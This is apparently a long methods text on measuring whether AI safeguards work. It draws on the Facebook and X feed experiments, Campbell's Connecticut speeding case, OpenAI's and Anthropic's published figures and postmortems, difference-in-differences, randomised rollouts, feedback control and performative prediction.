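Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the experiment did not test Meta's usual algorithm. Around the election, Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the feed, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit the spread of claims of voter fraud. Using other data from Meta, the researchers found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

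The public knows little about most of the 63 measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One demoted posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that they contained hate speech or incitement, and ended in early December. Another targeted posts with keywords about voter fraud and ended on 30 November. The comparison group's feed therefore changed during the three months.

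A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If 10% of the content in the chronological feed had been untrustworthy, the algorithmic feed would have had 5.9%. If the emergency measures had reduced the algorithmic feed's share by 24%, the ordinary algorithm would have produced 5.9 / 0.76 = 7.8%. Its advantage over the chronological feed would then have been 22% rather than 40.9%, or about half as large.

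The true correction could be quite different, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and their dates did not match exactly. The 24% also comes from comparing periods, which is weaker evidence than the randomised test it is used to question. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect, in which case the real reduction was larger.

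Guess and colleagues replied that their results were always specific to the algorithm Facebook used at the time and readers should not apply them to other periods. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they said their overall conclusions stood and noted that the original paper had warned about changes to the algorithm. Meta said it had been open about the measures. The study's independent observer said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later criticism of such partnerships, states that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the measures.

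The reply is correct about what the experiment estimated, because random assignment made the two groups comparable and the emergency measures did not change that. But to support the abstract's conclusion about algorithms in general, the experiment needed an ordinary algorithm as the comparison. The paper's warning was also too general for a reader to learn from it that the comparison feed had changed during the trial.

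The effect of a change can also depend on what users were using before it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment in 2023 with 4,965 users of X, formerly Twitter. The researchers recruited users through a survey company and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed, so they did not need X's cooperation. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction. For example, it raised the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable from 19.6% to 25.2%. Switching the algorithm off for people already using it had no comparable effect.

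Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following these activists after it was turned off. If something similar happens on Facebook, the 2020 null result does not show that its algorithm had never influenced anyone. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because people had chosen their original feed, and those who preferred the chronological one may have been easier to influence.

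A chatbot developer can easily make both mistakes. If it tests a new filter while extra staff are reviewing suspicious accounts after a scandal, it measures what the filter adds to the extra staff's work. If it tests a warmer personality by switching that personality off for people who have used it for a year, it may miss the habits they have already formed. The first mistake is easier to avoid, because the developer can freeze the comparison version, or at least log every change to it and publish the log with the result.

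### Safeguards that nobody should withhold

People in the comparison group usually go without the safeguard being tested. According to EMARKETER, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. A comparison group of 705,000 typical ChatGPT users would therefore include about 1,060 such people every week.

A developer can justify withholding a safeguard when informed people disagree about whether it does more good than harm, and when any harm from its absence would be mild and reversible. Reminders to take a break and a more reserved tone both meet these conditions. Kirk and colleagues obtained ethics approval and informed consent, and monitored participants throughout, whereas people in a commercial A/B test often don't know they are in one.

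Some safeguards fail that standard, and a developer should not withhold them from anyone for the sake of a test:

- directing a user who describes a suicide plan to emergency help
- blocking sexual conversations with children and sexual material about them
- refusing to help build weapons capable of mass killing, since the victims would be people who never agreed to take part
- repairing a known fault that exposes one user's conversations to another

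A developer cannot lawfully withhold a safeguard from a comparison group if the law requires it for every user. Legislatures across the United States introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

A developer can still compare two versions of a safeguard without leaving any users unprotected. Half the users in crisis might see a telephone number, and the other half the same number plus an offer to help them write to a friend. Because everyone sees the number, the test cannot measure how much it helps. The difference between two decent versions is also usually small. If one version leaves 4 harmful outcomes per 10,000 users and the other 3.8, detecting the difference would take about 15 million users per group.

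## Before-and-after comparisons and gradual rollouts

Most changes to safeguards never go through a randomised test. The developer switches the new version on for everyone and can then compare it only with the past, as the company that filtered dose questions did when it compared April with March. Social scientists worked out in the 1960s how such comparisons go wrong, largely by studying government reforms that also applied to everyone at once.

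### Forty fewer deaths in Connecticut

In 1955 a record number of people died on Connecticut's roads, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff began an unusually severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell by 12.3%, from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956. Ribicoff announced that the state had saved 40 lives and that the programme was definitely worthwhile.

Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, used this case to explain how many other things can produce such a fall. Campbell, an American psychologist, lists nine rival explanations. If a chatbot developer adds a filter and complaints drop, they would look like this:

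| Campbell's term | Why complaints might fall even if the filter does nothing |
|---|---|
| History | Something else happens at the same time, such as the end of the flu season |
| Maturation | Complaints were already falling as users learned what the chatbot cannot do |
| Instability | Complaints fluctuate, and this month happens to be low |
| Testing | The company publishes complaint figures for the first time, and the publicity makes users more careful |
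| Instrumentation | The company changes its complaint form or its definition of a complaint |
| Regression | The company acted after an unusually bad month, and a more ordinary one followed |
| Selection | The users with the filter differ from the users the company compares them with |
| Experimental mortality | The most dissatisfied users leave, so the company stops counting them |
| Selection-maturation interaction | Two groups of users were already changing at different speeds |

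Campbell wants the investigator to think of the plausible alternative explanations for a result and check them, for example against weather records or sales of seat belts. He does not think the mere possibility of another explanation discredits the result.

A longer record settled some of these questions for Connecticut. Deaths had generally been rising before 1955, so the fall in 1956 did not continue an earlier decline. Ordinary fluctuation was harder to dismiss, because the fall was the largest between 1951 and 1959 but only trivially larger than three others, and smaller than the rises of 1953 and 1955. The more persuasive evidence is that deaths did not rise again in any year up to 1959.

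Campbell also looked at four nearby states. Glass (1968), in *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment*, names them as Massachusetts, Rhode Island, New York and New Jersey. Their death rates fell in 1956 too, so weather or safer cars may account for part of Connecticut's improvement. But Connecticut's rate went on falling faster than theirs, and Campbell concluded that the crackdown had some effect, though he did not estimate its size.

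A change in record-keeping can make a successful reform look like a failure. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, reported petty thefts rose sharply because officers began recording complaints they had previously left out. Reported murders hardly changed. An AI developer that improves its filter and its detection of harmful replies at the same time could see a similar rise in recorded harmful replies, so it should keep the old detector running alongside the new one for a while.

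### A fix that follows a bad week

Campbell thought regression to the mean was probably the most common way reformers deceive themselves. If a figure fluctuates and someone picks out an extreme value, the next value will usually be closer to the average. An AI company that changes its safeguards after a terrible week, like a government that cracks down after a terrible year, will therefore usually see an improvement even if the change did nothing.

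Take a service that averages 20 safety incidents a week, whose developer makes a fix only after a week with 30 or more. If the weeks are independent and the fix does nothing, the developer should still expect 20 incidents in the following week:

- after a week with 30 incidents, the expected fall is (30 − 20) / 30 = 33%
- after a week with 36 incidents, it is (36 − 20) / 36 = 44%

If the incidents are also independent of one another, a week with 30 or more will occur about once every 46 weeks, and the following week will have fewer than 30 about 98% of the time. The developer would make roughly one useless fix a year and see an improvement after nearly every one.

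The expected fall is smaller when bad weeks tend to come together. If ρ is the correlation between one week and the next, and this week had x incidents, a simple forecast for next week is

20 + ρ(x − 20)

With ρ = 0.5 and x = 30, the forecast is 25, a fall of only a sixth. A week of 30 may also be the start of a lasting increase, caused by a new kind of scam, for example. In that case, a quick return to 20 would be evidence that the fix worked.

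The developer should therefore compare the weeks after the fix with the long-run average of 20, rather than with the week that prompted it. Campbell advises administrators to wait a year or two after an extreme before starting a reform. A developer facing a dangerous fault should not wait, but should fix it at once and accept that the next week's figures will be weak evidence of whether the fix worked. Campbell also sardonically advises officials who need a success, whether or not the reform is any good, to start in the worst year and the worst place.

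### How much one model varies

A developer needs to know how much a rate varies while the same model stays in use, even when nothing unusual happens. In their study of replayed ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues compared the variation in misbehaviour rates within each deployment with the change from one deployment to the next. The variation within a deployment was larger for the median category, but the change between deployments was larger above the 75th percentile, so the largest shifts came with a change of model.

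They warn that OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment, so some of the variation may come from changed safeguards rather than changed users. Chance probably contributed as well. Their GPT-5 sample had about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a behaviour that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies would appear less than once in an average week, and its measured rate would fluctuate even if nothing had changed.

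The realised rates of hateful content show how easily a developer could claim too much:

| Model | Hateful replies per 100,000 | Dates of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.4 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38.0 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0 | 12 to 26 March 2026 |

GPT-5.2 produced less than half as much hateful content as GPT-5.1, the model before it, and OpenAI could truthfully have reported that drop. But GPT-5.2's rate was still well above GPT-5's, and the next model in the table returned to GPT-5.1's level. The GPT-5.2 sample also includes the winter holidays, when students and office workers use chatbots differently.

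Anyone claiming that a new version is safer needs to show how much the old version's results normally varied. If harassment falls by 20% from one version to the next, but the old version's rate often moved by 30% from week to week, the fall is weak evidence that the new model is any better. A tripling would be much harder to attribute to normal variation. The developer can avoid most of this problem by running both versions over the same period, or by replaying the same conversations with each.

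### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the new version gave replies falling short of the desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often. Behind that headline are three kinds of comparison:

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
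|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in undesired replies in live traffic, compared with GPT-5 of 15 August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies in automated tests, previous GPT-5 and new version | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |
| Share of all messages showing signs of the problem | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

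The clinicians' figures support the direction of the fall in live traffic but cannot confirm its size, because they concern a different older model and a selection of difficult conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Such disagreement usually makes a difference between models harder to detect rather than creating one. But OpenAI does not say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply, and some of them may have written the ideal replies that OpenAI used in its work on the model.

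The live-traffic figures come closest to what users experienced, but they are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI gives no rate before or after, so a 65% fall could mean from 20% of such replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. It also does not say who or what graded the live replies. Only about 100 in a million messages would show signs of psychosis or mania, so false alarms could easily outnumber real cases, as with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly, and that future figures may not be comparable.

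Other things changed between August and October. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced plans to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and to introduce parental controls within a month. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had started testing the routing (quoted in Willison, 2025). For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65% fall to the improved model and the additional safeguards together, so nobody could tell from that figure how much the new model contributed.

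The automated tests avoid these problems, because OpenAI gave both versions the same tasks. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the new tests on mental health and emotional reliance were built around cases that its existing models handled badly. This can exaggerate an improvement, much as measuring a fix after a bad week can. If two versions each failed on 10% of prompts, and their failures were unrelated, then on a test made only of the old version's failures, the old version would score 0% and the new one about 90%, although neither is better overall. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the August version scored 27% on mental health. The selection could hardly account for the whole rise to 92% unless the August version had been doing quite badly.

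The addendum also reports some slightly worse results. The share of hallucinated answers on a test of short factual questions rose from 49% to 52%, and the score on extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. Changes this small may be noise, but publishing them is good practice. Campbell also looked for side effects of the Connecticut crackdown, and found that more people were driving with suspended licences afterwards.

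Together, the figures are good evidence that ChatGPT's replies moved closer to what OpenAI wanted. The size of the change in ordinary use is uncertain, and none of the figures measures what happened to users.

### Three faults at once

When several changes overlap, people may correctly notice that a system got worse but still not find the cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one such case. In August 2025 users complained that the company's Claude models were giving worse answers, and engineers eventually found three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

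| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4, on 0.8% of its requests at first and 16% in the worst hour | Fix from 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | 2 September |
| A bug in the software that translates code for the chips | 25 or 26 August | The model sometimes lost the most probable next word; confirmed for Haiku 3.5 and suspected for others | 4 to 12 September |

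A graph of complaints would have been misleading about when the routing fault began. The fault was already more than three weeks old when negative reports spiked on 29 August. That day, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong type of server. Anyone looking for a recent cause would have found that change and the two deployments of the previous few days. Anthropic did not immediately connect the spike with the routine change.

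Users' reports also conflicted, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too. Some people had persistently bad service while others noticed nothing, and the first reports looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic had released its changes to small canary groups first, but its evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

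Anthropic distinguished the faults mainly by how they worked, not by when complaints rose and fell. Stray Thai characters pointed to one kind of error, and engineers could reproduce the chip-software bug in isolation. They never reproduced that bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there anyway. This was sensible because an easy rollback needs less proof than a claim about causes.

The bug had also been present before August, but a workaround from December 2024 had hidden it. Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had solved the underlying problem. A developer that removes a filter that seems redundant could expose a hidden weakness in the same way.

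In spring 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also seemed to decline in general quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes, made on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April. Two unrelated experiments made one of the faults hard to reproduce. Another change, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed weeks of internal testing. Engineers found the damage by deleting lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff had been using different builds from the public, so their experience did not reliably predict what customers would see.

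InfoQ also describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found. Outsiders with good logs can evidently detect changes in a system even when they cannot see what the developer did.

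### Subtracting what happened elsewhere

If a change reaches only some users, the developer can use the others to estimate what would have happened anyway. Economists call the method difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer introduces a safeguard in Canada but not in Australia. Monthly reports of harmful advice fall from 40 to 30 in Canada, and from 38 to 33 in Australia. The estimated effect is

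(30 − 40) − (33 − 38) = −10 − (−5) = −5

A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the safeguard with preventing 10 reports. Comparing the changes in the two countries assumes that without the safeguard Canada's reports would also have fallen by 5, to 35. Under this parallel-trends assumption, the two countries can start at different levels, but their reports must change by the same amount when neither has the safeguard.

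Nobody can test the assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened without the change. The developer can check whether reports in the two countries moved together in earlier months, which helps but does not guarantee that they would have continued to. The assumption is likely to fail if the developer chose Canada because its reports had just jumped, since Canada's figure would then fall further than Australia's through regression to the mean.

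The result can also depend on whether changes are measured in absolute numbers or percentages. Suppose reports fell from 40 to 30 in Canada and from 100 to 87 in a larger comparison country. Canada's fall of 10 is 3 smaller than the comparison country's fall of 13, so the safeguard looks harmful. But a 13% fall, like the comparison country's, would have taken Canada from 40 to 34.8, so in percentage terms the safeguard seems to have prevented about 5 reports. A developer should choose the scale before seeing the results, and preferably choose a comparison country that starts with a similar number of reports.

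With counts this low, random variation could also be larger than the effect. If reports arrive independently, the standard error of the −5 estimate is about √(40 + 30 + 38 + 33) ≈ 12, and the plausible range runs from −28 to +18. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes any trend the two groups share, but it also adds that group's random variation to the estimate.

The parallel-trends assumption often fails for AI services. One country's students have exams while another's are on holiday, and a chatbot that has just launched somewhere will attract a different mix of users each month. The effect of a worldwide model update cancels out only if it is the same in both countries. Interference can also occur if Canadians can reach the unfiltered version through a foreign connection.

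### When groups start at different times

A gradual rollout creates many such comparisons, because each group starts on its own date. For years economists usually combined them in a regression with a term for each group, a term for each period, and one coefficient for the effect of the change. *Why not two-way fixed effects* explains that this method also uses groups that already have the change as comparisons for groups that start later. If the effect on the early group is still growing, the regression subtracts that growth from the estimate for the later group.

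In this example, each group would have 40 incidents a month without the filter. The filter prevents 5 incidents in its first month and 10 in its second, as staff learn to tune it.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, filter from month 2 | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| Group B, filter from month 3 | 40 | 40 | 35 |

Between months 1 and 2, comparing A with B gives the correct answer, (35 − 40) − (40 − 40) = −5. Between months 2 and 3, comparing B with A gives (35 − 40) − (30 − 35) = 0, so B's filter appears useless. The regression estimate is the average of the two, −2.5, although the filter always prevented at least 5 incidents a month and prevented 6.7 on average. If it had prevented 20 incidents instead of 10 in A's second month with the filter, the estimate would have been +2.5, wrongly indicating that the filter increased incidents.

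The remedy is to compare each group only with groups that do not have the change yet. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2024) does this by estimating the group and period terms from observations without the change, subtracting them from all the data, and then measuring what remains for the treated groups. This method still depends on parallel trends and requires a group without the change. Both groups have the filter in month 3, so no method can recover that month's effect from these figures alone. A developer who wants to know whether a filter's effect grows or fades should keep a holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version for longer.

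### Choosing the order by lot

Campbell pointed out that a government can rarely introduce a reform everywhere on the same day, so places usually receive it in whatever order is convenient. He proposed choosing the order at random. During the rollout, the places that get the reform early serve as the experimental group and those that get it late serve as the comparison. Every place gets the reform eventually, which makes this easier to defend than withholding it from some places.

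AI developers are well placed to randomise their rollouts. If a service has a million accounts and a computer randomly picks the 1% that receive a new filter first, then the next 9%, and so on, each step before the last is a randomised test. If the developer instead starts with its newest customers, or with the country where it expects the least trouble, the rollout still limits the damage from a bad update but gives a much poorer estimate of the update's effect.

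Introducing a change gradually without randomisation can make its effect harder to detect. Campbell warned that a simple before-and-after record can reveal only abrupt and decisive changes, because a slow one looks like the background trend. If a filter lowers weekly complaints from 40 to 30 over ten weeks, the count falls by about one each week, while chance alone typically moves it by about six. Randomising the order in which users receive the filter solves this, because the developer can compare users with and without it in the same week.

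Randomising the order helps little when there are only a few units, such as four countries, or when the developer cannot responsibly delay an urgent fix. The comparison also lasts only as long as the rollout, so a six-day rollout will miss slow harms such as emotional dependence. If the developer adjusts the filter between steps, the early and late groups will have received different filters.

### Switching a safeguard on and off

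Sometimes all users have to share the same version, for example when a monitor watches all traffic for coordinated attacks. The developer can then alternate periods with and without the change, which software companies call a switchback.

Psychologists used the idea on roads long before. Van Houten, Nau and Marini (1980), in *An Analysis of Public Posting in Reducing Speeding Behavior on an Urban Highway*, measured speeds with concealed radar. They put up a sign showing the percentage of drivers who had not been speeding the day before and the best record so far, then covered it and later showed it again. The sign reduced speeding, most of all among the fastest drivers. Covering the sign and showing it again makes this evidence more convincing than Ribicoff's figures, because the weather could explain the result only if it had changed along with the sign each time.

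A developer should choose at random the periods when the filter is on. If it ran only on weekdays, its effect couldn't be separated from the differences between weekday and weekend use. Randomising also lets the developer calculate exactly how likely a result is to occur by chance. There are 252 ways to pick five days out of ten, so if the filter has no effect, the chance that its five days are the five with the fewest incidents is 1 in 252.

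The method relies on the effect ending when the safeguard is turned off. Suppose a filter cuts daily incidents from 40 to 30, but its lingering effect keeps them at 35 on the days after it is turned off. The developer will then measure a benefit of 5 fewer incidents a day instead of 10. Excluding data from a gap between periods can help if the effect fades within hours or days.

Switching a safeguard on and off gives a clean comparison only if the effects of one period fade before the next, and for many AI safeguards they won't. A user whom the chatbot refused on Monday may not return on Tuesday, an agent's task may run through several switches, and an assistant with long-term memory carries material from one period into the next. Attachment to a chatbot grows over weeks, so daily switching would hardly affect it. An attacker who notices the pattern can wait until the filter is off, which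 makes switching a poor way to test defences against deliberate misuse. Switching suits mild, quick effects, such as whether a new warning makes people rephrase a question within the same conversation.

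## When a safeguard changes the data used to judge it

A developer that keeps adjusting a safeguard, or trains new models on what passes through it, changes the records it will later use to judge the safeguard. Collecting more records of the same kind usually doesn't fix this. In most cases the developer has to deliberately add some randomness, or measure something that the safeguard doesn't influence.

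### A filter whose effect disappears from the record

Consider a developer that tightens its filter when attacks increase and loosens it when they subside, to avoid refusing legitimate users. Let

h = a − b·s

where h is the number of harmful incidents in a week, a is the attack pressure (the incidents that would occur with no filter), s is the filter's strictness in points, and b is the number of incidents that each point prevents. The developer wants to hold incidents at a tolerable level c, so it sets

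s = (a − c) / b

Substituting this into the first equation gives h = a − (a − c) = c. With b = 4 and c = 20, three weeks might look like this:

| Attack pressure | Strictness | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 20 |
| 80 | 15 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 |

Without the filter there would be 60 to 100 incidents a week, but a plot of incidents against strictness is a flat line, and someone reading it may conclude that the filter does nothing. The line would be equally flat if each point of strictness prevented 8 incidents instead of 4, because the developer would then choose strictness levels of 5, 7.5 and 10.

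A developer who reacts too weakly gets an even more misleading record. If the developer here raised strictness only to 12.5 in the second week and 15 in the third, weekly incidents would be 20, 30 and 40. Each extra point of strictness would appear to add 4 incidents, when it actually prevents 4.

Economists know this problem as Milton Friedman's thermostat. The American Prospect quotes a version from the blog Worthwhile Canadian Initiative, in which a passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a driver trying to keep a constant speed on a hilly road. The gas pedal moves up and down while the speed hardly changes, so the passenger could conclude that the pedal has no effect on speed.

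Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller that holds a quantity steady against outside disturbances. The controller's output had a correlation of only 0.002 with that quantity, although each directly affects the other. Its correlation with the disturbance was −0.999, although the two are connected only through the controlled quantity. Longer records would not reveal the missing correlation. Measuring the attacks wouldn't help the developer either, because strictness follows attack pressure exactly, so the developer never has two weeks with the same pressure but different strictness to compare.

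Small random changes in strictness restore the evidence. Suppose the developer adds a random amount u to its usual setting:

s = (a − c) / b + u, and therefore h = c − b·u

If a coin toss each week sets u to +1 or −1, there will be 16 incidents in each stricter week and 24 in each looser one. The difference of 8 incidents over 2 points gives the correct effect of 4 per point, and the average stays at 20. The developer has to compare incidents with u, not with total strictness, because most of the variation in total strictness still comes from the attacks. In this example, a regression on total strictness would give an estimate of only about 0.2 incidents prevented per point.

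If incidents arrive independently, the developer needs roughly ten weeks for an 80% chance of detecting this effect. Changes half as large would need about forty weeks. Staff must also keep each change in place until the week ends. If they expect 24 incidents and tighten the filter in response, they remove the variation the changes were meant to create.

Control engineers have long accepted this trade-off. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) notes that an experiment that yields informative data worsens control while it runs. Mobile wireless systems, for instance, put a sequence that carries no message into every data packet. This seriously reduces capacity, but the systems stop working without it. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that, for a common class of linear models, a bounded probing signal makes data from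 a controlled system informative if the signal varies richly enough over time.

Varying strictness separately for each user is usually less disruptive than varying it for everyone at once. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) studies a similar problem on a simulated platform deciding what to pay its suppliers. Giving each supplier a slightly different random payment cost the platform much less than trying widely different payments on the whole market. But the suppliers' individual responses didn't show how changing everyone's payment would feed back through the market, so the paper had to account for that separately. A chatbot developer would face the same difficulty if users shared answers with one another.

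The random changes measure only the effect of making the filter a little stricter or looser than it is now, not the effect of turning it off. If even slightly more harm is unacceptable, the developer can limit the random changes to stricter settings, which still yields evidence but causes some extra refusals.

### Learning about requests that were blocked

When a filter blocks a request, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had gone through. Similarly, banks don't learn whether rejected borrowers would have repaid their loans, and employers don't learn how well the people they didn't hire would have worked out. If the developer retrains the filter only on requests the filter allowed, it may keep making the same wrong refusals indefinitely.

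The developer can fill the gap with a random audit, in which it lets through a randomly chosen fraction of the requests that the filter would have blocked and tracks what happens. It can audit doubtful refusals more often than well-founded ones, as long as it records each request's chance of selection and weights each result by the inverse of that chance. An audited request that had a 5% chance of selection then counts as 1 / 0.05 = 20 requests. Statisticians call this method the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

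For example, an AI agent sends emails for its users, and a filter blocks those that look like spam. In one month it blocks 10,000:

| Filter's judgement | Blocked | Chance of audit | Audited | Actually spam | Estimated spam among all blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 20 | 20 / 0.05 = 400 |
| Confident | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 10 | 10 / 0.01 = 1,000 |

The filter stopped an estimated 1,400 spam emails, or 14% of what it blocked, along with about 8,600 legitimate ones. Without the weights, the developer would have calculated a spam share of 30 / 420, or about 7%. The plausible range for the number of spam emails is wide, about 900 to 1,900, mainly because the audit included only 20 of the confident cases.

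This audit let 30 spam emails out, which is tolerable. A developer could not use the same method on requests for help with building a weapon. Instead, the developer can have reviewers read a random sample of the blocked requests. This exposes nobody to harm, but the reviewers can judge only the requests, not what the users would have done with an answer.

Without random audits, a system that decides where to look for problems can keep choosing the same places because it learns only from what is found there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that sends police officers to the districts where it predicts the most crime. Officers find crimes only where they go, and those findings are added to the software's data, so it sends more officers to the same districts.

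The model is an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two districts. Each day someone draws a ball to decide which district an officer visits, then puts it back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. When both districts have the same crime rate, this process doesn't move the urn towards an equal split. If it starts with 600 red balls and 400 black ones, the red district will keep receiving about 60% of the patrols. If it starts with one of each, every long-run division of patrols between the districts is equally likely.

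When the crime rates differ, even by as little as 10% versus 11%, all patrols in the urn model eventually go to the district with more crime. A fair division would give that district about 52%. But this result describes an infinitely long run. With rates this close, and if old data are never discarded, officers would typically have to record more than 10²¹ crimes before the district with more crime received 99% of patrols. In any real city, early luck would therefore matter far more than this long-run result.

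The loop is faster when the gap is wider and old data lose influence. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using past crime records and estimates of drug use. The busier district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days. Adding crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where officers go, reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

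Their repair uses the same weighting as the audit. If 90% of patrols go to district A, the software discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those in B. If crime rates are equal, each district then contributes 0.09 of the crimes an officer would find there on constant patrol (0.9 × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B). The repaired urn settled near the true rates. When Ensign and colleagues applied the repair to the data fed into PredPol, a commercial policing program, its predictions fluctuated around the correct values. The repair assumes that officers on patrol discover crime in proportion to its true rate, so it will fail if they stop and search people more readily in one district.

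An AI company's abuse team could create a similar loop by mostly inspecting the kinds of accounts where it has found abuse before. It can prevent this by reserving some inspections for randomly chosen accounts.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can also change the outcome itself. If a bank predicts that a borrower will default and so charges a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative and ask what happens when someone keeps retraining a rule on the outcomes it has influenced.

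Write θ for the numbers that define the rule, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it, and ℓ(z; θ) for the rule's error on a case z. Each retraining finds the rule that would have done best on the data produced under the last one:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ(t))

A rule is stable if retraining returns the same rule. It is optimal if it has the lowest average error of any rule when each is tested on the data it would produce.

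Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable rule if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the rule, γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the error changes as the rule or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two rules by at most εβ/γ. If that number is 1 or more, retraining may never settle on one rule.

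The simplest case has a single variable. A developer forecasts the number of scams its service will see next week, and assigns reviewers in proportion to the forecast. With no reviewers there would be μ = 10 scams. Each forecast scam changes the actual number by ε, which is negative because reviewers prevent scams. (The theorem's ε is the size of this number without its sign.) If each new forecast equals the last actual number, then

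θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t)

Starting from a forecast of 5:

| Revision | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = −0.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| ε = −1.2 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 3.4 |

With squared error, β equals γ, so the forecasts converge when the absolute value of ε is less than 1. In the first row, they settle at 10 / 1.5 ≈ 6.7. In the second, the stable forecast is 10 / 2.2 ≈ 4.5, but each revision overshoots it by more than the last. The equation would eventually predict a negative number of scams, which is impossible, so the developer would end up alternating between forecasts of 10 and 0, with too many reviewers one week and none the next.

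This developer could fix the problem by making smaller revisions. If each new forecast is the average of the old forecast and the latest number of scams, the forecast in the second case goes from 5 to 4.5 and then to 4.55, where it stays. Averaging doesn't help if ε is above +1, as it would be if each predicted default caused more than one further default.

A stable rule isn't necessarily the best one. In the scam example the stable forecast is also optimal, because it can match the outcome exactly. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, which can stand for the bank's borrowers. Let X be +1 for a high-risk group and −1 for a low-risk group. The bank predicts a default probability of 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. With squared error, the two solutions are

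stable: θ = μ / (1 − ε)

optimal: θ = μ / (1 − 2ε)

If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable rule has θ = 0.25. It predicts that 75% of the high-risk group will default, and 75% do. The optimal rule has θ = 0.33, predicts 83%, and raises actual defaults to 77%. Its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 versus 0.188) because exaggerating the risk pushes more people towards the predicted outcome. The rule is optimal only for the bank's prediction error, and it is worse for high-risk borrowers because more of them default.

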